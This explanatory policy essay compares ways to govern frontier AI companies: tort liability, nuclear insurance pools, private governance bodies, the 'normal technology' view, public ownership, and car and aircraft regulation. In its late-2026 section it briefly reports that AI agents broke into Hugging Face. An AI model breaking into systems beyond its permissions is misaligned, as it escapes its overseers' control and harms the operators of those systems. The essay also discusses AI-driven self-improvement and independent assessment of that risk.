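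With only five near misses per accident, each would have to cost the company $360 billion, which is more than it has. Weil acknowledges that his scheme depends on frequent near misses, and says that if they are rare, governments may need to consider requiring approval before release. A company might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would base damages heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. Courts would then have to estimate that correlation as well as the risk of catastrophe.

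Near misses also need to be disclosed. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. An internal memo describing a danger could help plaintiffs. So Weil's proposal would work better if developers also had to report incidents and were penalized for hiding them.

### The nuclear precedent

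American law has dealt before with damage larger than a company's assets. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged private investment in nuclear power by limiting what a plant's owner would owe after an accident. In return, owners assume all liability for radioactive damage to the public and give up most legal defences, so victims can recover money without a long fight over who was at fault (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

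Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the covered reactors contribute, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors, each liable for up to $158 million, which brings the total to about $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge lifts it above $16 billion. Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the full sum could take more than six years to arrive. Congress would have to approve any payment beyond the limit, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

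A pool of $16 billion would cover less than 1% of the $2 trillion accident in the example. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes the general point that capping liability does not limit the harm. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap a subsidy for nuclear power, while supporters say the law guarantees victims some compensation quickly. Both can be right, because a scheme can pay victims quickly and still give owners too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

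*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes adapting the scheme to AI, with strict liability for the developer alone, compulsory insurance, and a liability cap well above what the developer could pay by itself. Bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so a scheme with a cap that high would be better than none. Weil rejects the cap for AI because he cares more about preventing a catastrophe than about compensating victims. He also points out that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make the most powerful AI systems safe.

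But Weil would like to borrow the shared layer, so that all frontier developers would share liability for a catastrophe caused by any one of them. If five companies had $200 billion each, victims could claim up to $1 trillion. The company deciding on the release would still have only its own $200 billion to lose, so its calculation would not change. Its four rivals, however, would together gain $4 billion from the delay, which would give them good reason to press for it, although the five companies as a group would only break even.

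### Lobbying and unforeseen choices

Public rules depend on governments that may lack the staff, knowledge or will to write them. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, agree with Gadinis that developers understand the technology best. A government can hire some of the developers' staff and demand access to their records, but it will probably still understand the technology less well than they do. Strict liability avoids part of this problem by leaving the choice of precautions to the developer. Government approval is the most important instrument when the damage would be too large to pay for, but it cannot avoid the problem.

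Companies also try to shape the rules. Strine would require a supermajority of shareholders to approve any plan for political spending and would ban company donations to partisan committees. But company money influences the legislatures that would have to pass these reforms.

Special ownership has not kept companies from trying to shape AI rules. In 2024 Anthropic opposed a version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and asked for less enforcement before harm occurs. In 2026 someone leaked a federal AI bill that the company had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic may sincerely have thought its proposals were best for the public, but it would also have been bound by them.

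The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras objects that no set of rules can keep up with AI. She argues that car safety involves a clear object with a specific use, while people keep changing what AI is for and how it works, so the companies themselves need a new design. Strict liability partly answers her objection because it covers harm of any kind, not only harm from forbidden acts. But it doesn't answer it for harm too large for a company to pay for. If the rules also fail to foresee such harm, preventing it depends on the judgement of the people who control the company, which is a good reason to care who they are.

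Supporters of public rules reply that special ownership can weaken the demand for law. A legislator who believes that wise trustees are in charge may see less need for a regulator, which is the misplaced trust that Strine fears. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says laws came late because AI used to look like a mundane consumer technology and few policymakers believed warnings about what it would become. That explanation is convenient for the head of an AI company, but it would apply equally if every developer had ordinary owners.

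A country can combine special public rules with changes to how companies govern themselves. Strine proposes changes to both laws and boards, and Carter would have the law prescribe the boards. The two approaches conflict mainly when a company gets lighter regulation in exchange for better internal governance, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest. If the trustees then failed, the public would have fewer legal protections.

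## The case for governing AI like other technologies

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes the idea that AI is more dangerous, or changes faster, than the technologies that ordinary companies and laws have handled before. The case for mission-driven ownership and special public rules depends on that idea. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't imply that its effects will be minor. They expect people to stay in control of AI, and its largest economic effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adjust without drastic new policies. If they are right that most harm depends on how people use AI, it also matters less who owns the company that trained it.

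### From invention to adoption

The essay distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and people's decisions to adopt those products. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used software development as an example. The large language model is the method, a code editor built on it is the product, and early adoption is individuals using the editor to make simple apps.

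Each stage of putting AI to use has its own speed limits. A model that reads X-rays well does not help patients until a company builds a product around it, a regulator accepts the product, and hospitals decide who checks the results. A better model does not make the hospital reorganise faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious.

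Unreliable products also slow adoption. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote a paper suggesting that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. An agent that pays 99% of 10,000 invoices correctly makes 100 mistakes, and a company might need nearly as many staff as before to find them.

Slow adoption gives governments time to respond to lost jobs, but it offers no protection against criminals, who can misuse a model the day they get it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a separate argument about safety, and they say a reader can accept either argument without the other.

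### Resilience instead of controls on developers

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was affecting the labour market slowly, but thought its dangers were unlike those of earlier technologies because even developers cannot foresee them. That could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some models.

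In their reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Requiring approval for new models would do at least the first two.

They object mainly that such controls would not work for long. Limits on nuclear weapons are partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they argue, because the core techniques are widely known and models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To gain more than those few months, a government would have to restrict downloadable models and license releases, and then extend the restrictions as the technology spread.

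Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments could help hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software. These defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and have ended up helping defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet was less secure than this suggests, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites.

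In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner describes the months before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" for preparing defences. But defenders can use that time only if they know what the newest models can do, which is a good reason to make developers disclose it. Kapoor and Narayanan also support transparency and auditing requirements. They disagree with advocates of special rules mostly about whether a government should be able to block a release.

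Resilience also requires competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal response so far has been "underwhelming", and that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate while a ban needs only a few officials. If lawmakers follow their advice against restrictions but do not fund the defences, the public gets neither kind of protection.

### Competition, investors and early rules

The economic case for ordinary ownership is that customers can leave a company whose AI is unreliable, and investors can replace managers who waste money. Special corporate structures weaken investors' power to do this. If an ordinary AI company fell a year behind because its managers chose the wrong research programme, its shareholders could vote out the board. In a public benefit corporation where trustees choose most of the board, managers could blame the delay on caution. Outsiders would find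 that hard to check, and the board could accept the excuse without fear of being voted out by shareholders.

This is a real drawback, but it is not unique to mission-driven companies. At Meta, an ordinary company, Mark Zuckerberg's votes protect him from other shareholders just as effectively. Investors also mainly punish lost profit, even when society gains from it, as with the $5 billion delay.

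Competition may also be weakening. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that two or three companies were becoming an oligopoly, with the best models and the money to build the next ones. Downloadable models that are a few months behind still limit what these companies can charge. More competition might not make AI safer, though, because a company with close rivals has more to lose by delaying a release.

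Rules written early can make an oligopoly worse. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% from one with $100 million. Lawmakers usually try to spare small companies by regulating only models above a technical threshold. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball objects that today's frontier models will soon be ordinary, so a fixed threshold eventually covers small companies too. Thresholds can also miss models that are plainly at the frontier. Some thresholds written before developers began training models to reason at length would not have covered the first models trained that way.

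Ball expects regulators to defer to the companies they oversee, because the companies know more. But he points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and he worries as much about pressure from other industries. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could ask a central AI regulator to protect their work, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review whatever an AI produces. This is a prediction based on how regulation has worked elsewhere. A law that only required developers to disclose test results would give these groups much less to lobby for.

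### Ball's private governance bodies

Ball agrees that frontier AI needs new governance, and doubts that punishing people who misuse it would be enough. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each case, while the developer would have little obligation to prevent the next one. But he does not want a single government regulator.

Under his framework, a legislature would let the government authorise and oversee several private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, and that body would check that the developer met a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires. In return, the developer would be protected from tort suits (claims for compensation) over harm done by users who misuse its models. It would still have to obey consumer protection and civil rights law. A developer that did not join would remain under the existing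 rules.

Ball's safeguards include making models harder to trick into ignoring their restrictions, monitoring for illegal requests, and giving models to the government for national security tests before release. The bodies would examine the whole company rather than each model, because developers now update models almost weekly. They could also pass safety information between competitors that might otherwise fear an antitrust investigation.

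Ball prefers private bodies partly because they could compete to find better methods and partly because he expects Congress to underfund a public one. He notes that the agency that enforces American limits on chip exports has outdated computer systems and too little money, despite support from both parties.

Developers might join the most lenient body, much as Weil fears they would choose lenient auditors. Ball includes safeguards against this, though a poorly funded government might struggle to enforce them. Protection from lawsuits will also attract few developers if courts rarely hold them responsible for their users' crimes. It would be much more valuable under the strict liability that Weil wants, but granting it would remove much of the financial pressure that Weil relies on. Because the protection covers misuse by users, it does not obviously apply to an AI agent that causes harm nobody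 asked for.

### The premises in late 2026

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later its successor could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. Narayanan and Kapoor never assumed that progress would stop. In their guide, they told readers that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change their confidence in the thesis. That is consistent, but it means that only evidence about AI's effects outside the laboratory can count strongly against their economic argument.

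The guide also said that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. That judgement now looks weaker. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then studied the company for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in pace (summarised in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

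METR's estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in that study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI.

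Narayanan replies that automating tasks is different from automating the whole research process. In a September 2026 note, he predicted that people would keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. METR's newer tests give this some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

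But models' judgement is improving too. Anthropic took cases where its researchers had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models because it includes only people's mistakes, so the rise is more informative than either score.

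Narayanan's position has shifted as well. The 2025 guide said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. By September he called a fully closed self-improvement loop, with no people in it, a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. He still doubts that such a loop would produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system.

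Regulating that loop would require a special rule for frontier developers. Sector regulators would be poorly placed to enforce it, since they mostly see products, and the loop could close inside a company before there was a product to inspect. Even METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* explains. So the best current case for ordinary rules has an important exception, and governments would need new inspection powers to apply it.

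The premise of slow adoption has held up better. In spring 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could cite average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures can miss people whom companies never hired. Narayanan also says that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. Anthropic's research staff reported much larger gains in a March 2026 poll, where the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output. Both accounts could be true, because a company that builds AI tools is likely to adapt to them first.

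*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier inventions. Slow adoption so far is weak evidence of how quickly companies would adopt AI if it could do much of the work of reorganising them. Kapoor and Narayanan now put more stress on reform. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, calls institutions a source of stability that needs "serious reforms". This makes it harder to argue that existing regulators can manage as they are.

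Their safety argument has weakened more. The guide said keeping AI under control did not seem "particularly hard", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence against that. But the damage was limited, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. No one has tested whether resilience would contain a much larger attack. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if their worldview is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

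## The case for public or shared control of AI companies

If AI becomes far more powerful than earlier technologies, trustees and regulators may both be too weak to control it. Trustees choose their own successors, and regulators leave a company's owners to decide whatever the rules don't cover. Supporters of public control want citizens to be able to replace the people who make those decisions, as they can replace a government. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, objects in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* to letting "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" dictate AI's future.

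Taxing AI companies and redistributing the money would not meet this objection. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that redistributing income leaves differences in wealth, and therefore in power, largely unchanged. Sanders also argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people. That is a better argument for sharing profits than for sharing control, because a photographer whose pictures helped train a model may deserve payment without deserving a vote on its release.

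Public ownership could also correct the incentives in the earlier example, where a $5 billion delay would lose the company money but spare society an expected $10 billion in damage. A government that owned the company would have reason to count the full $10 billion, because its voters would suffer the accident. But it might count only the harm to its own voters. If more than half the damage fell on other countries, a government that ignored foreigners would release the model without the delay. This is the best reason to prefer an international owner to a national one.

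### Four designs

Proposals for public or shared control differ in who appoints the managers, who pays and who can stop a project. These are the usual arrangements:

| Design | Who appoints the managers | Who pays | Who can stop a project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationalisation or a state-led project | The government, often with the legislature's consent | Taxpayers and customers | The government, or the legislature by withholding money |
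| International laboratory | A council of member states | Member states | The council |
| Public AI beside private companies | A public agency or university | Taxpayers | The public body, for its own project only |
| Cooperative | A board that the members elect | Members, lenders and customers | The members or their board |

A government could nationalise AI by taking over existing companies or starting its own project. O'Neill and colleagues see a strong argument for nationalisation and quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee: "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." The journalist Spencer Ackerman likewise calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control (Ackerman 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*).

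O'Neill and colleagues also suggest an international institution like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each of CERN's member states has one vote on its council, which appoints the director-general, and richer states contribute more money. An AI laboratory organized this way would have to consider harm in all its member states. But CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, which suits physics much better than an AI model that could help someone build a weapon. The AI laboratory would have to keep secrets, even though its member governments do not fully trust one another. The country that hosted the computers could also seize them.

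Public AI, as the white paper by Public Knowledge proposes it, adds a public alternative to private companies without replacing them. In September 2025, for example, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model they had trained on a public supercomputer. Such a project can serve schools and researchers and provide the state with staff who understand the technology. It makes people less dependent on a few companies, but it cannot stop those companies from releasing a dangerous model.

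In a cooperative, each member has one vote, however much money they put in. O'Neill and colleagues cite research suggesting that democratically owned and not-for-profit businesses are more likely to meet people's real needs than companies owned by shareholders. But worker ownership alone could make the safety problem worse. If the 5,000 employees in the earlier example owned the whole company, the $5 billion delay would cost them an average of $1 million each. Not-for-profit status would remove much of the temptation to avoid such a delay, but the company could no longer attract capital in the usual way.

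O'Neill and colleagues recognise that AI affects all of humanity. They propose treating it as a global commons, with several overlapping bodies making the rules and citizens' assemblies giving the public a say. An assembly could advise a company against releasing an AI system, but it would need legal powers over the company to prevent the release.

### The monopoly on fissile material

The United States once decided that a technology was too dangerous for private owners. In *Letter to Senator McMahon* (1946), President Harry Truman wrote that the government must be the only owner and producer of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction in a bomb or a power plant. He accepted that a government monopoly had disadvantages, but thought them "small compared to the danger" of letting anyone else own materials that affected the whole nation's safety.

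Congress agreed, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred all fissile material in the country to a new Atomic Energy Commission and promised the material's private owners just compensation. Only the commission could own plants that produced fissile material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The commission could supply researchers and doctors with small amounts, and had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards. Private companies could own uranium ore, but generally needed a licence to transfer it.

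The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and taxpayers paid for the work. Congress also set up a committee of 18 senators and representatives, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".

In a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker explain why so few people objected to the government's monopoly on atomic technology. The atomic programme had begun as a secret wartime project to build a bomb, and the start of the Cold War made the government more determined to keep the technology to itself. Some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had opposed big government throughout their careers, championed the monopoly. The main fight was over whether the military or civilians should run the programme.

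The monopoly ended in stages. Officials at the commission thought private industry was best placed to develop nuclear power, and industry pressed for access. A 1954 law let companies build and run reactors, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel. President Lyndon Johnson said the government ownership requirement was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" (Johnson 1964, *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*).

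Money was another reason. The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) estimated that continued ownership might have required the government to invest $3 billion or $4 billion in reactor fuel by 1980. Under the new law, power companies could buy their fuel immediately and had to own it after June 1973.

The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) let companies own nuclear fuel but preserved the government's authority to regulate the fuel and the plants that used it. Companies also still relied on the Atomic Energy Commission's plants to enrich their uranium, the step that makes it usable in most reactors and, taken further, in bombs.

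### Which reasons apply to AI

Truman's main reason applies to AI if a private owner could do comparable damage with it, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. The conditions that made the nuclear monopoly easy to impose are mostly absent for AI. In 1946 the government had built the nuclear industry itself and was almost its only customer, whereas private investors built today's AI companies, which sell to banks, schools and millions of ordinary people. In this respect AI looks more like nuclear power in 1964, when a growing civilian industry was a reason to end public ownership.

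Fissile material is also easier to guard than software, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. AI's closest equivalent to an enrichment plant is a large data centre, which inspectors can find and switch off. A government could own the biggest data centres and let companies own the models they train there, much as power companies owned the uranium that the commission enriched. It could then refuse computing power to a dangerous project without running an AI company. Owning the data centres would do little to control models that developers had already trained, or methods that need fewer chips.

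The monopoly did not keep the technology from other states either. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, three years after the act. An American monopoly on AI would similarly restrain American companies and leave foreign ones free to continue.

One argument for public involvement in AI is that a public laboratory could give a regulator some experience with the technology, even if private companies continued to build the most capable models. When Congress switched from government ownership of nuclear fuel to licensing private owners, the Atomic Energy Commission had been making and handling the fuel for almost 18 years. An AI regulator would start with far less experience.

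### Proposals in Washington

Recent American proposals have focused on government stakes in companies. In August 2025 the federal government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. In June 2026 President Donald Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, but Anthropic was not taking part. Small stakes like these give the public some of the profits but almost no control. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends".

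Sanders's bill, which he introduced the same month, goes much further. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of 50%, in stock (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). A seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to his Senate office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI business. Roll Call wrote in June that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass the bill.

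Sanders also wants the government to have equal representation on each company's board. If that means half the seats, the public's directors could block a risky release that came to a vote, but the other directors could also block an order to delay one. The public directors' power to stop a release would then depend largely on whether managers needed the board's approval for it.

The fund would pay dividends to everyone in the country, which might make voters less willing to accept a delay. But any one delay would have a small effect. If the fund owned half the company in the example, its share of the $5 billion would be about $7 per American. A pause by the whole industry would cost voters much more.

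A government can also get a veto without buying half of a company. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share", which lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI company could include a veto over the release of new models. It would cost taxpayers little but give one politician a great deal of power over the company.

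### Abuse of power and rivalry between countries

Adam Thierer writes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that all of them are wrong. A more serious objection to government control is that states, unlike companies, can imprison people and wage war. A government that alone controlled the most capable AI could use it to watch its opponents, or to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Voters could remove that government only if elections were still fair.

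Supporters of public control can reply that private ownership offers limited protection, since a government can buy the same systems from companies or compel them by law to cooperate. They can also propose dividing power within the state, as Congress did in 1946 when it created a joint committee to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission. Mazuzan and Walker describe the committee as a powerful and sometimes highly critical watchdog. But most of the commission's work was secret until 1954, so voters could not judge it. The commission also had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and Congress broke it up in 1974, largely because the last two jobs conflicted. A state-owned AI laboratory would need an independent regulator, as a private one does.

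Public projects may also speed up a race between countries, because a rival is likely to see a national AI project as a military threat. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, most members of the US Atomic Energy Commission and their scientific advisers opposed building the hydrogen bomb. President Truman had the power to overrule them, and fear of the Soviet Union gave him a strong reason to. He ordered work to go ahead in January 1950.

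Private companies race too, and merging them into one project would at least end the race within a country. It might also make a treaty easier to carry out. Truman expected public ownership to help because the commission could immediately apply any international agreement on inspections. Countries still did not agree to put atomic energy under international control, so a single owner in each country is not enough to secure a treaty. An international laboratory would address the race between countries more directly, but only if the main rivals joined it and limited their own projects.

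### Staff and cost

Governments rarely pay as much as AI companies, and many researchers might refuse to work for a government. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem, because hiring the thousands of scientists and engineers it needed would have caused long delays. It therefore kept the wartime system, in which the government owned the plants and contractors ran them. Union Carbide operated the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, General Electric made plutonium at Hanford, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

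A government could hire AI companies on the same fixed-fee terms. They would then lose little from a delay, unlike companies that depend on sales. But the government would still rely on the contractors' staff to tell it about dangers, much as regulators and trustees do now. The staff would also have more choice of employer than nuclear engineers had in 1946, when the law left no private industry for them to join. The best researchers could leave for a competitor unless the government took over every AI company, and even if it did, they could go abroad.

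Taking over the companies would be expensive because the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Sanders's office values half of the largest AI companies at $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. A president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no power to take over the country's steel mills without it.

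Sanders's tax is meant to let the government acquire stock in the companies without paying for it. The companies would almost certainly argue in court that this was a seizure of property. Even if they lost, investors might put less money into American AI for fear of a second tax. Supporters who want AI to develop more slowly may not mind lower investment, but it would also reduce the value of the public's half of the stock.

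## Cars, aircraft and rockets: how they are regulated and owned

Cars, airliners and rockets can all kill people, and in the United States ordinary for-profit companies make nearly all of them. If public rules have made these products acceptably safe, AI companies may not need trustees or state owners either. Under these rules, carmakers certify their own cars, aircraft makers need official approval at several stages, and rocket companies need a licence that mainly protects people on the ground.

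### Cars

About 51,000 people died on American roads in 1966, and the number had been rising for several years. That September Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes and enforces these standards. The first, for seat belts, took effect in March 1967, according to NHTSA. Later ones cover parts such as windshield wipers, door latches, tires and airbags.

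In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and they can sell it without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has run its own compliance tests since 1968. Self-certification works because the standards describe tests that anyone with the equipment can repeat. In one of them, a car hits a solid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour while instruments measure the forces on a dummy's head and chest. If the agency's result differs from the carmaker's, engineers can repeat the test with another car.

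A carmaker that discovers a safety defect after the sale has to notify owners and repair the car for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the carmaker refuses. Injured people can also sue, and a carmaker can't escape liability just by showing that the car met every federal standard. Takata, a Japanese supplier, went bankrupt in 2017 during a US recall of some 67 million of its airbag inflators, which could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. The carmakers that had installed the inflators still had to replace them, so the remedy did not depend entirely on Takata's assets.

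The death rate on American roads is now a fifth of what it was in 1966, when about 5.5 people died per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025. At the 1966 rate, about 183,000 people would have died in 2025, instead of an estimated 36,640.

Federal standards explain much of the fall in the road death rate, but not all of it. NHTSA estimates that they saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012 and cut the risk of death by 56%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. The estimate starts six years before the 1966 act, so it must include some equipment that carmakers fitted before any federal standard required it. The death rate had also fallen by more than two thirds between the early 1920s and 1966, without federal standards. Better roads, better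 hospitals and laws against drunk driving helped too.

Progress on road safety in the US has stalled. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* gives a rate of 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2014, slightly lower than in 2025. About 100 Americans still die on the roads every day. People put up with this partly because they value driving and partly because the deaths come one or two at a time. Because the deaths are spread out this way, the regulator also has thousands of crashes a year to learn from.

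### Aircraft

An aircraft maker needs three kinds of approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA grants a type certificate for the design after engineering analysis, ground tests and test flights. It grants a production certificate once the maker shows that its factory can build planes that match the design. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate before it may carry passengers.

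The FAA requires any failure that would destroy an aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which it takes to mean less than about one chance in a billion per hour of flight. Nobody can test a plane for a billion hours, so engineers estimate the failure rates of individual parts and calculate how likely those parts are to fail together.

After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because it often has to criticise the FAA, which is part of that department. The board can't fine anyone or write rules, and victims can't use its conclusions as evidence when they sue for damages. These limits make it easier for companies to cooperate, and they partly answer Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks.

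This system has an excellent record. American airliners went almost 16 years without a crash that killed more than one passenger, from February 2009 until January 2025, when an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed abroad after American regulators had approved the model. The first crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and the second crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020). Boeing had fitted larger engines to a 1960s design to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading, and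 MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

Congress requires the FAA to run a programme that delegates some certification work to manufacturers, and Boeing's own employees did part of the safety checking on the 737 MAX. Critics told Good Morning America that this created a conflict of interest. The House Transportation Committee (2020), in a report by its Democratic majority's staff, blamed the plane's crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the problem was that the plane was "compliant and not safe".

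The FAA understandably delegates checks to Boeing, which has far more engineers who know the plane. An AI regulator would be under even more pressure to delegate. Weil objects to auditors whom developers choose and pay, and at Boeing the people doing the checks were the company's own permanent employees.

The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX should have been enough warning for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to ground the plane. A few weeks later, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before the software was ready.

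Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly it. But the crashes cost the company more than $20 billion, so a safer design would have paid for itself many times over. It would have been good for both the company and the public, unlike the delay in the earlier AI example, which was good for society but bad for the company. Boeing's managers misjudged a risk that shareholders would have wanted them to avoid, and trustees who relied on the same managers for information might have misjudged it too.

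Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue the directors for failing to monitor safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million. This supports Strine's proposal for a board committee that watches for harm from a company's main business. An ordinary company can set up such a committee without changing its owners.

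In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over which of a manufacturer's employees may do delegated work. The FAA had already taken back responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX jets. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again.

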